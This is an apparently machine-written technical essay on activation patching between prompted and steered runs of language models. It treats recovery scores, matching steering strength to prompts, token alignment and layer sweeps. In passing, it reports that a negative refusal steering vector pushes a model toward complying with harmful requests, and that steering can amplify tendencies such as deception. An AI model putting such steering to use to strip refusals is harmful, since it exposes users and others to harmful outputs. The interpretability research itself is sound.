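# Patching activations between prompted and steered runs to find where their computations merge

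## The question, and the concepts needed to test it

In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a neural network into another and measures how the output changes. Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its internal values as it runs. Researchers can patch between a run with an instruction in the prompt and a run with a steering vector to test whether both produce the same behavior through the same internal steps.

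A language model can translate an English word into Spanish when its prompt contains an instruction to do so or a handful of English words with their Spanish translations. The same model can also do this without either. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) mixed up the example translations in the prompt of a Llama model (one of Meta's open-weight language models), so that "dog" might appear beside "gato" and "cat" beside "perro". They then added a vector, scaled by a factor of 10, to the activations at layer 8, which moved the model's answers strongly back toward the right Spanish words.

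In the base run, the model receives the plain input, with no instruction or steering vector. In the prompted run, it receives the same input with an instruction or demonstrations that produce the behavior. In the steered run, it receives the plain input with the steering vector applied. The question is whether the prompted and steered runs come to use the same mechanism and, if so, from which layer on.

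The answer affects how much we can learn about ordinary prompting from steering experiments. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) caution against treating the ease of steering a model as evidence that prompts can have the same effect. No published experiment appears to run the whole comparison with a prompt and a vector of equal strength. Shih and colleagues do one part of it by comparing a steering vector with the activations that correct demonstrations produce.

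### Inside the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates that vector. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out the normalization steps, as

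$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added. A researcher can therefore replace one component's contribution without changing the others at that layer.

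Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several heads in parallel, and each head has two separable parts. The query-key part (QK) determines which positions the head reads from, by comparing a query computed at the current position with keys computed at the others. The output-value part (OV) determines what the head copies from those positions and what it adds to the stream at the current one. A position can read from itself and earlier positions, but never from later ones. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains this rule for readers without a machine-learning background.

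When the prompt contains an instruction such as "answer in Spanish", the word "Spanish" sits at a particular position. The QK part can select that position, so heads at the end of the prompt can read from it at any layer. The steered run has no such word, but its vector is already in the residual stream. A head could carry that vector onward through the OV part even if the QK part selected the same positions as in the base run.

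The other half of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream. The values between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Barez and colleagues describe heads as mostly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts. A "component" can be a head, an MLP, or a smaller unit such as a single neuron or a direction in the stream.

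### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe is a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on prompts that show a behavior and on prompts that do not, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{with}}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{without}})$$

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) built an "answer in German" vector this way from paired German and English prompts. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They added it at every token position, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushed the model toward refusing harmless requests, and a negative $\alpha$ pushed it toward complying with harmful ones.

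The choice of prompts used to compute a steering vector matters for any comparison with prompting. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same inputs with and without an instruction, so its vector is the average change that the instruction causes at a given point in the model. A vector computed from German and English texts may also include the difference between reading German and reading English.

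Shih and colleagues' Spanish vector is a function vector, a variant built from the outputs of attention heads. They found the heads whose outputs most improved the answer when inserted into the shuffled prompts, then averaged those heads' outputs at the last token over 45 correct prompts. Projecting this average back into the residual stream gives the vector.

A prompt changes the same stream, so one can write prompting as an addition too. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) writes the activations of the prompted run as those of the plain run, at the same response tokens, plus a difference $\Delta$. This difference depends on the model's weights, both prompts and the tokens generated so far, and it varies between layers and between tokens. In the simplest setup, a steering vector is a constant added at one layer, so the steered run is identical to the plain run before that layer. The prompted and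 steered runs therefore cannot reach the same state before the layer where the vector is added.

### Patching as a causal test

Patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* and illustrated it with a drug that gives patients headaches. The headaches lead them to take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug therefore affects health both directly and through the aspirin, and separating the two effects requires controlling aspirin use independently of the drug. In a network, the intermediate step is a neuron or an attention head.

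Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" as the next word from about 0.14 to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it takes with "man". Researchers can run the same network under both conditions and compare the results, which they can't do with a patient.

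*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three forward passes. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. The second pass uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researcher replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation is probably important for the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which corrupted the prompt with noise, defines an activation's indirect effect as how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer.

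The same passes work when the runs differ by an instruction or a vector. A patch copies an activation from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient. Each layer depends only on the residual stream that comes out of the layer before it. Copying the stream at every position would therefore turn the recipient into the donor from that layer on, and we would learn nothing about where the behavior comes from. An informative patch copies one position or one component and takes the rest from the recipient.

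Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. Denoising copies an activation from a run that shows the behavior into one that lacks it, to test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies an activation from a run that lacks the behavior into one that shows it, to test whether the activation it replaces was necessary. In the Spanish case, denoising would put a head's output from the prompted run into the base run and check whether the model produces Spanish. Noising would put that head's output from the base run into the prompted or steered run and check whether the Spanish disappears.

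Restoring a component and removing it need not have opposite effects. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, removing A alone breaks the behavior, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, because B is still in its base state. If either one is enough for C, restoring A alone brings the behavior back, but removing A alone doesn't break it. The effect of a patch can therefore depend on the state of the rest of the model (an interaction effect). Other components may also change their output after a removal in ways that offset it (compensation).

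### The recovery score

A single patch rarely turns a behavior fully on or off, so the results need a scale. The recovery score is

$$R = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{base}}}{Y_{\text{reference}} - Y_{\text{base}}}$$

where $Y$ is a measure of the behavior and the reference is the prompted or the steered run. It gives the share of the gap between the base run and the reference that the patch closes. Zhang and Nanda normalize their results in the same way, with 0 for the output of the corrupted run and 1 for full restoration.

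Suppose the input word is "dog", and $Y$ is the logit of "perro" minus the logit of "dog", where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before computing probabilities. $Y$ is −2 in the base run and 6 in the prompted run. Copying one head's output from the prompted run into the base run raises $Y$ to 1, so $R = (1 + 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.375$, and the head alone restores 37.5% of the gap. Copying the head's base output into the prompted run lowers $Y$ from 6 to 5. The score is then $7/8$, or 0.875, so removing the head's prompted output eliminates only 12.5% of the gap. When a head restores more of the gap than its removal eliminates, another component may be able to do part of the same work.

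Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the other common measures because components add to the residual stream and therefore add, approximately, to the logits. Probabilities change less evenly, since an increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that merely damages the model can also raise the logit difference by lowering the logit for "dog", which looks like a gain for "perro", so the two logits are worth checking separately.

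### Three possible answers

Suppose the instruction and the vector produce Spanish equally often. The vector may put the model into much the same state as the instruction does, at layer 8 or soon after. If so, copying the last token's state at layer 10 from either run into the base run would produce Spanish, and the same later heads and MLPs would carry the effect.

The routes may instead start separately and meet at a later component. The instruction might act through heads that attend to the word "Spanish", and the vector through MLPs that the instruction hardly affects. Both routes might then reach a group of heads around layer 20 that the model needs to get from "dog" to "perro". Removing the contribution of those heads would stop the Spanish in both runs, while removing one of the earlier components would stop it in only one.

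The routes may also meet only in the output, with the vector raising the scores of Spanish words through components that the instruction does not use. Patching the last token's state after the final layer cannot distinguish this case from the others. That state determines the scores for the next token, so copying it always reproduces the donor's answer, whatever happened earlier.

In a real model, part of the steering effect may also pass through shared components while the rest bypasses them. Mishra and colleagues prove, under assumptions they consider practical, that almost surely no prompt reproduces the internal behavior that steering induces. A shared state therefore cannot be identical in both runs, but later layers can use it to the same effect.

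### What behavior and cosine similarity leave open

All of these possibilities end in the same Spanish words, so counting Spanish answers cannot distinguish them. Getting equal counts from prompting and steering also takes some work. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, difference-of-means steering scored 84.5% on average, while two prompting methods scored 67.7% and 67.3%.

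Shih and colleagues got roughly similar behavior from two different edits to a model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a sequence of moves, and found a small subspace of the residual stream that held part of that state. When they directly edited the value in that subspace, the model applied the next move to the edited value on 80% of held-out items, in one version of the task. A function vector produced the intended next state on 64.3%. But the two changes to the stream had a median cosine similarity of only 0.254, and between 5.7% and 13.4% of the function vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the subspace. This is good evidence that the edits differ where they enter the model. As Shih and colleagues note, though, later layers may turn the function vector's contribution into the same state that the direct edit writes.

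Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It takes little compute and is a natural first check on whether a steering vector resembles the change that a prompt makes. However, it compares the vectors across the whole residual stream, while a later attention head may use only a small part of it. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, in a stream that can have tens of thousands. Cosine similarity can therefore be low even when two vectors agree in the part a head uses, or high when they differ there.

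Cheng and colleagues found that steering vectors can have low cosine similarity and still act through shared components. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, two small open-weight models, they made refusal vectors for the same layer by three methods: a difference of means, training on next-token prediction, and training on preferred responses. The pairwise cosine similarities were between 0.10 and 0.42. For each vector, they then found a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries its effect. When they steered with one vector and set everything outside another vector's circuit to its base value, most of the steering effect survived, whereas random circuits of twice the size kept less than 10% of it. The experiment compared only steering vectors, so it did not test whether a prompt would use the same circuit.

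## Making the prompted and steered runs comparable

The prompted and steered runs should differ in what produces the behavior and in as little else as possible. If the prompted run translates 95% of the words and the steered run only 60%, a patch between them also carries over that difference in strength. The runs can also differ in text quality, number of tokens, and which items they succeed on. Any of these differences can be mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

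### What to match

The narrowest measure is the margin between two candidate next tokens, which Shih and colleagues compute as the log-probability of the target answer minus that of an alternative. It can be computed for every item, even when the model answers wrongly, and it is sensitive to small effects of a patch. But it ignores how much probability goes to other tokens. Suppose the prompted run gives "perro" a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.03, while the steered run gives them 0.20 and 0.01. "Perro" is 20 times as likely as "dog" in both runs, so both margins are ln 20, or about 3.0. Yet the steered run puts 79% of its probability on other tokens, compared with 37% in the prompted run.

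Comparing the whole output distribution exposes this. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_t p_{\text{prompted}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{prompted}}(t)}{p_{\text{steered}}(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example it is at least 0.41, depending on how the runs spread the rest of their probability. The drawback is that it also counts differences that have nothing to do with the behavior, such as a preference for "El perro" over "perro". No steering strength is likely to remove all of these, so the divergence is more useful as a report of the remaining mismatch than as the thing to match.

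Flattery or a persona shows up only over several sentences, so researchers let the model write and have a second language model rate the text. The ratings need to cover coherence as well as the behavior, because a strong vector also damages the writing. *Steer Like the LLM* reports scores averaged over three persona traits. On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, a difference-of-means vector scored 74.8 out of 100 for the intended trait at a strength that gave a coherence of 80, close to the prompt's 71.6. At a strength that matched the prompted text's coherence, the vector scored only 34.8.

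Other groups set a minimum standard for the steered model. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a success only if it expresses the target and remains readable. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) chooses the strength that gives the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's unsteered score on a test of general ability. A minimum standard excludes ruined text, but the steered run can still be much worse than the prompted one, so it is safer to require equal coherence when patching.

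Once the two runs produce different words, those words make their later activations differ, regardless of what the instruction or the vector is doing. So it makes sense to use the judge to choose the steering strength, but to measure the effect of the patches by a margin at a fixed position.

### Equal averages can hide different items

Suppose each run translates 60 of 100 words correctly. The successes might fall like this:

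| Number of words | Prompted run | Steered run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | correct | correct |
| 30 | correct | wrong |
| 30 | wrong | correct |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

The averages match exactly, but the runs agree on only 40 words. When both runs have a 60% success rate, the number of words they both get right can be anything from 20 to 60. Patching the last token's state from the steered run into the prompted run therefore copies the state of a failure into a success on 30 words. The margin will probably fall on those words even if the two runs share every component on the others.

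The effect of steering seems to vary a lot between inputs. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) cites work by Tan and colleagues, who found that spurious biases account for a substantial part of a vector's effect on individual inputs, and that on some concepts the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

A conservative approach is to keep one coefficient for all items, compute the difference between the prompted and steered margins on each, and repeat the analysis on the items where that difference is small, say below 0.5. If the patching results change much between the full set and this subset, the mismatch was contributing to them. Giving each item its own coefficient could make every pair of margins equal, but the coefficient would then depend on the prompted run's result for that item, and the experiment would no longer test a fixed vector.

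### Choosing the steering strength

The researcher runs the steered model at a series of values of the coefficient $\alpha$, plots the behavior against $\alpha$, and finds the value at which the curve reaches the prompted run's level. The steps between values need to be small, because a tenfold step can take the effect from almost nothing to its maximum. Zhu and Zhu chose among 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, which was enough for their purposes. *Steer Like the LLM* used a binary search and then interpolated between the two nearest values.

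Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account of the shape of these curves. They model both methods as changes in the probability that the model assigns to a concept, such as a persona. Demonstrations act as evidence for the concept, and a steering vector shifts its starting probability. With the symbols adapted to those used here, their equation is

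$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $b$ is the log-odds with neither demonstrations nor steering. The constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ come from fitting the data. Because the exponent is below 1, each further demonstration adds less than the one before.

The main data were yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, with up to 128 demonstrations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues note that the equation fits averages better than raw responses, so it can help match prompted and steered runs on average but not on each item.

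The equation also gives an exchange rate between the two doses. A run with $N$ demonstrations and no vector has the same log-odds as a run with a vector and no demonstrations when

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma N^{1-\kappa}}{a}$$

Take invented values of $b=-4$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$. Equal doses are then:

| Demonstrations | Steering coefficient | Log-odds | Probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
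| 16 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 6 | 99.8% |

Each row adds 2 to the log-odds. This raises the probability by 38 percentage points between the first two rows, but by less than 2 between the last two. A prompt with 100 demonstrations and a vector with a coefficient of 4 would therefore look matched on any test set of ordinary size, although the prompt has the stronger effect.

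The mismatch comes back when we remove components. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the log-odds in both runs. Without it, the prompted run falls from 6 to 3 and still shows the behavior 95% of the time, while the steered run falls from 4 to 1 and shows it 73% of the time. From these percentages, we might wrongly conclude that steering relies on the head and prompting has a backup.

We should therefore match the runs on the sloping part of the curve, where a small change in dose visibly changes behavior. Good prompts often perform at the ceiling, so we may need to weaken the prompt. If it contains demonstrations, we can use fewer. For an instruction, vaguer wording or harder items may lower the success rate to about 70%. Matching at two or three levels is better than matching at one, since two curves can cross at a single point and differ everywhere else.

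In the equation, the effects of prompting and steering add, and Bigelow and colleagues take the good fit as support for a common mechanism behind the two. This is weak evidence for shared components, because we would also expect the effects to add in the log-odds if two separate routes each raised the score of the same answer and met only in the output.

The sigmoid shape also fails with very strong vectors. Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability of the persona's answer then returned to 50%, chance on a yes-or-no question, even after long contexts full of demonstrations. Bas and Novak saw something similar in text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, which they steered toward 50 behaviors with coefficients from 1 to 20. Ratings of the behavior typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. The same rating can therefore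 occur at two coefficients, and the lower one is the right choice because the vector already disrupts the model at the higher one.

The sweep is hard to avoid. Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between how well a vector steers and the separation between the positive and negative examples used to build it.

A steered run has another dose besides $\alpha$, namely the number of token positions that receive the vector. Zhu and Zhu added vectors only at the last token of the prompt, or there and at the next four tokens, and often retained much of the control that comes from steering every generated token. They also worked out how to trade positions for strength. If a later token attends to position $i$ with weight $w_i$, then adding $\lambda v$ at several positions has roughly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding $\beta v$ at one position $j$,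 with

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i w_i}{w_j}$$

If four positions receive equal attention, steering at just one of them takes four times the strength to match steering at all four. Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, against steering at 128 positions, and the predicted strength gave the smallest average difference of those they tried. The approximation is good when the vector hardly changes where the head attends. It covers only one head's output at one layer, and Zhu and Zhu still chose their strengths by the model's behavior. Steering at a single position also suits a patching experiment because the vector enters at one known place and affects later tokens only through their attention to the context, much as a prompt does.

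The steering setting should be chosen on data separate from the data used to compare the runs. Shih and colleagues chose the task, layer and coefficient on calibration prompts, then ran their comparison on 64 new ones. Ye and colleagues report the best score over a grid of layers and strengths. That is reasonable for finding out what a vector can achieve, but it would be misleading for matching two runs, because the best score among many settings is partly due to luck.

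### When one method cannot reach the other

Sometimes no steering coefficient matches the effect of a prompt. When Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a public figure such as Marie Curie, the average rating was 51.4 out of 100, against 89.1 for prompting. For stock characters such as pirates, the scores were 67.1 and 88.7. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for undesirable tendencies such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a disposition but cannot easily supply knowledge, such as the details of a scientist's life.

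That explanation is plausible, but their test used one kind of vector at one layer. *Steer Like the LLM* added vectors at every layer and trained them to imitate the activations of prompted runs. At equal coherence, these vectors beat the prompt on two of three models. On Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, they scored 95.8 for persona traits, compared with 91.5 for the prompt. But with vectors at every layer, the steering no longer enters at a single layer, which makes it much harder to say where the two runs merge.

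Prompting can also fall short. Zhu and Zhu asked models to give the final answer to a math problem in plain text rather than in the boxed format they seem to default to. Steering controlled the format better than prompting did.

If the gap remains, we can weaken the stronger method until their average scores match, or choose another behavior. Weakening is risky when the scores are ratings, because different behaviors can have the same average. An average of 51 may come from responses that are all half in character, or from a mixture of good impersonations and complete failures. The distribution of ratings therefore needs to match as well as the mean.

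### Aligning the tokens

Patching requires matching token positions, but the prompted input, "Answer in Spanish. dog", has more tokens than the steered input, "dog", so some positions in the prompted run have no counterpart in the steered run.

One remedy is to give the base and steered runs a neutral instruction of the same length, which then counts as part of the plain input. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tried three kinds of uninformative text. They used Wikipedia passages of roughly the same length and probability as the real instruction, instructions for unrelated tasks chosen in the same way, and strings of tokens, each sampled to be about as likely under the model as the token it replaced. The attention heads they identified as most important hardly changed between these versions,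 or between short and longer instructions.

This is reassuring for work on heads, but I would not assume that it carries over to every measurement.

If the filler text is an instruction for another task, it may trigger that task's behavior, and a random string may put the model in an unusual state. Running the comparison with two kinds of neutral filler shows whether the result depends on which one is used.

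Leaving out the neutral text can also cause problems. Davidson and colleagues selected heads by comparing real instructions with uninformative ones, but then tested the resulting vectors on inputs with no instruction. They give this mismatch as one reason those vectors worked less well than vectors from demonstrations. Demonstrations are easier to match. Shih and colleagues' shuffled examples contain the same words as the correct ones and keep the answer in the same position, so every token has a counterpart.

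Another remedy is to patch only the tokens that both runs share after the instruction. If the instruction comes first, this shared suffix includes the input, the markers that open the model's turn, and the response. If the instruction comes last, only the markers and the response remain. If the instruction is mixed into the request, as in one of the datasets in *Steer Like the LLM*, the input has no clean shared suffix, and that paper steered only the response tokens.

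The last token before the response is a natural first site. Ye and colleagues compared how well vectors built from activations at various positions steered three models. Vectors from the last token of a prompt with an instruction and no answer had an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer that already showed the behavior. The state just before the response seems to hold more of what produces the behavior than the states after the behavior has appeared. They improved their vectors further by subtracting the state at the same point in a matched text without the target content, which removes what the question and the chat format contribute.

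When we patch only the suffix of a prompted run, the instruction stays in place. Even after we replace the last token's state, attention heads in later layers can still attend to the word "Spanish" and may restore the behavior. The same patch is therefore a weaker test of necessity in the prompted run than in the steered run, unless we also replace the instruction's activations or block attention to them.

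For longer outputs, both runs can receive the same response. *Steer Like the LLM* has the prompted model write a response, then feeds that text to the model again after the plain input. Each response token then has a counterpart in the other run, and differences in wording cannot cause differences in activations. Zhu and Zhu give an example in which steering a single token makes the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse without further steering. They leave open whether the vector made a lasting change to the model's state or the word "Sorry" is enough to keep the refusal going. Holding the response fixed addresses this question, because any remaining difference comes from the state.

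With a fixed response, the gap between the runs shrinks as the text goes on, because after ten words of Spanish the base run will probably continue in Spanish too. Early response tokens are therefore the most informative. Repeating the test with a response generated by the steered run would also be useful, since text from the prompted run may bias the results toward the prompted computation.

Prompted and steered runs are easier to compare when the instruction is short. Zhu and Zhu proved that, for one attention head at one layer and with the rest of the context held fixed, changing an existing token's state can have exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a prompt token. The change alters both how much attention the existing token receives and what the head copies from it. For the same change to work at another reading position, that position's query must differ from the original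 query only in certain directions. For a head with 128 dimensions and one added token, the query can differ in 126 or 127 directions without breaking the match. With a 20-token instruction, that number can fall to 107. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch in attention outputs tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and the number of steered tokens.

### What the instruction has added by a given layer

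Even with aligned tokens, the effects of the instruction and the vector build up differently across layers. *Steer Like the LLM* separates a prompt's accumulated effect from its local effect. The accumulated effect at layer $\ell$ is the prompted run's difference $\Delta$ from the plain run, which includes everything the instruction has changed in layers 1 to $\ell$. The local effect is what layer $\ell$ itself adds by attending to the instruction. To measure it, the researcher passes the prompted activations from layer $\ell-1$ through layer $\ell$ twice, once unchanged and once with the activations at the instruction's tokens replaced by unsteered ones, and takes the difference between the outputs.

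Suppose that in the prompted run, each layer from 5 to 12 adds 1 unit in a "Spanish" direction. At layer 8, the local effect is 1 and the accumulated effect is 4, so adding a vector of 4 units there reproduces the prompted state at that layer. But later layers in the prompted run still attend to the instruction and bring the total to 8 units by layer 12, while the steered run stays at 4, if we ignore what later layers do to the vector. To match the prompted behavior, the vector has to be about 8 units, twice the accumulated effect at layer 8.

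Matching behavior and matching the state at the steering layer can therefore be incompatible. This may be part of why effective steering vectors can be so large, though it hardly explains the 26-fold and 77-fold excesses that Shih and colleagues measured. The present comparison should match the two runs on behavior and test the difference in their states.

The local effect can also guide the choice of steering layer. *Steer Like the LLM* measured it for three models and three persona traits. In 8 of the 9 combinations, the layer used for single-layer steering, chosen following earlier work, was the last layer with a large local effect or the layer right after it. By that point the instruction has made most of its contribution, so a single vector has less to compensate for.

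Within a response, the prompt's effect was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the text could turn toward or away from the trait, and weak at many other points. In Llama 3.2 3B, *Steer Like the LLM* compared the change made by steering with the change made by the prompt, dividing the size of the difference between the two changes by the size of the prompt's change. A score of 1 means that the steered state is as far from the prompted state as an unsteered state is. Single-layer vectors scored above 1 at the layer where they were added and below 1 in later layers, so the steered and prompted states became closer as the computation went on. The same test measured how closely differently worded instructions for the same trait resemble each other, which is a useful baseline for judging vectors. Vectors trained at every layer to match the prompt resembled it even more closely than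 these equivalent prompts resembled each other.

### Items on which only one run succeeds

A run that fails to translate "dog" has no successful computation to compare, which is a reason to keep only the items on which both runs succeed. Many studies filter in a similar way. Davidson and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, used the five best instructions for each task, and dropped tasks on which any of the five had fewer than 20 successes. For persona traits, *Steer Like the LLM* trained its vectors only on responses that a judge rated as coherent and showing the intended trait.

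Filtering like this works well for building a steering vector, where the aim is a clean example of the behavior. In a comparison of mechanisms, it changes which words are compared. Only 30 of the 100 words in the table above would remain, and these may well be common words that the model is already close to translating in the base run, so almost any push in the right direction works. From a shared mechanism on those 30 words, we would learn little about the 60 on which prompting and steering gave different results, where we are most likely to find separate mechanisms.

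If the model samples its responses, items can also pass the filter by chance. An item on which each run succeeds half the time passes a quarter of the time, and if the responses are sampled again, both runs will still succeed only a quarter of the time. Selecting items on one set of responses and measuring on another avoids this problem, as does using margins instead of sampled answers.

Excluding responses with missing ratings is a less obvious form of selection. Bas and Novak treated refusals and responses without a usable score as missing. If 20 of 100 steered responses have no score and the other 80 average 60, the reported mean is 60. Scoring the 20 as zero would lower it to 48. Strong steering produces more broken text, so excluding missing scores can make a steered run look better matched to the prompted run than it is.

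A report should therefore give the number of items in each of the four groups in the table and the number of unscored responses in each run. It should compare the excluded and retained items on base-run margin and anything else that affects difficulty, such as word frequency. It should also give the main patching result for both the retained items and the full set.

The items on which one run fails are also worth patching separately. On the 30 words that only the prompted run translates, we can copy the last token's state from the prompted run into the steered run at each layer. If patching at layer 10 or any later layer restores the right answer, the steered run's later layers can still use the prompted state on those words, and the failure comes from what the vector supplied. If only patching the last few layers restores it, the steered run may have lost something that the prompted run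 uses in the layers between.

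## Patching layer by layer to find a merge layer

Once the prompted and steered runs match in behavior and their tokens line up, we can look for the layer from which their states are interchangeable. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches of the residual stream and moving to single components later. A sweep over layers is a sensible coarse start, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each has 1,024 heads to test but only 32 layers.

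### The six patches

Take the word "dog" again, with an instruction to answer in Spanish in the prompted run and neutral text of the same length in the base and steered runs. The vector enters the steered run at layer 8. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model three times, as the base, prompted and steered run, and store the residual stream after every layer.
2. Choose a site to patch, such as the last token's state after layer 10.
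3. Run the model six more times. Each time, overwrite the site in one run with its stored value from another, and let the later layers compute as usual. The six patches are prompted into base, steered into base, prompted into steered, steered into prompted, base into prompted, and base into steered.
4. Record the margin between "perro" and "dog", and convert it to a recovery score.
5. Repeat for every layer and every item, and plot the average score against the layer, with one curve per patch.

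In a 32-layer model, this takes 192 patched runs per item. The reference for the recovery score is the donor when the base run is the recipient. Otherwise, it is the recipient before patching, so a score of 1 means the patch didn't change the behavior, and 0 means the behavior fell to its base level.

Patching from the prompted or steered run into the base run is a denoising test, and patching in the opposite direction is a noising test. Swapping states between the prompted and steered runs tests whether one run's state has the same effect as the other's.

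The curves become meaningful at layer 8, just after the steering vector is added. Before that, patching from the steered run is the same as patching from the base run. Copying the prompted state into the steered run at layer 5 would give a run with both the prompted state and, later, the vector.

### Why an unchanged output is ambiguous

The swaps are hard to interpret, even though they look like the most direct test of a shared mechanism. Both runs already answer "perro", so a swap will often change nothing. This could be because the two runs have the same state at that site, because the recipient has another route to the answer, or because the site plays no part in the behavior.

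In a toy model of the problem, components A, B and C are each off (0) or on (1), C = max(A, B), and the model answers in Spanish whenever C is on. The instruction switches on A, and the steering vector switches on B. If we copy A from the prompted run into the steered run, C stays on, so the output doesn't change even though steering never used A. Resetting A to its base value stops the Spanish answer only in the prompted run, because A was already off in the steered run. C is on in both runs, so copying it from either run into the other, or into the base run, produces Spanish.

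Now suppose the instruction and the vector both switch on A, and B stays off. The table compares this shared route with the separate routes, and includes a component D that has no effect on the output. In the table, 1 means the patched run answers in Spanish.

| Patch | A, separate routes | C, separate routes | A, shared route | D, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted into base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
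| Steered into base | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted into steered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steered into prompted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base into prompted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base into steered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Copying from the prompted run into the steered run gives Spanish in every column, so that patch alone is uninformative. The pattern to look for is four successes followed by two failures: patching either state into the base run produces the behavior, swapping either state for the other preserves it, and resetting the site in either run removes it.

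Real scores fall between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to overrate a swap. Suppose the margin is −2 in the base run and 6 in the prompted run. Copying the steered state into the prompted run gives 5.2, a recovery score of 0.9. But if copying the base state into the same site gives 5, the score is 0.875 even when the site contains nothing useful. A better measure is the share of the loss from a reset that the other run's state prevents:

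$$S = \frac{Y_{\text{swap}} - Y_{\text{reset}}}{Y_{\text{recipient}} - Y_{\text{reset}}}$$

Here the ratio is (5.2 − 5)/(6 − 5) = 0.2, so the steered state replaces little of what the prompted state contributes. When a reset barely changes the output, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can't be used to measure replacement at that site.

Redundancy can also occur within a single run, for instance if the instruction switches on both A and B. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that redundancy is very common in neural networks and concludes that methods that remove components probably miss many causes. When a site restores the behavior in the base run but resetting it has no effect, we should reset it together with other candidates before dismissing it.

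### One state can contain two routes

The residual stream at one position can contain both A and B. Suppose both are directions in the last token's state at layer 10, and C is a component at layer 20. Swapping the whole state replaces "A on, B off" with "A off, B on". C stays on, and all six patches give the pattern expected of a shared site. A sweep over the residual stream would therefore place the merge at layer 10, even though the routes don't meet until layer 20.

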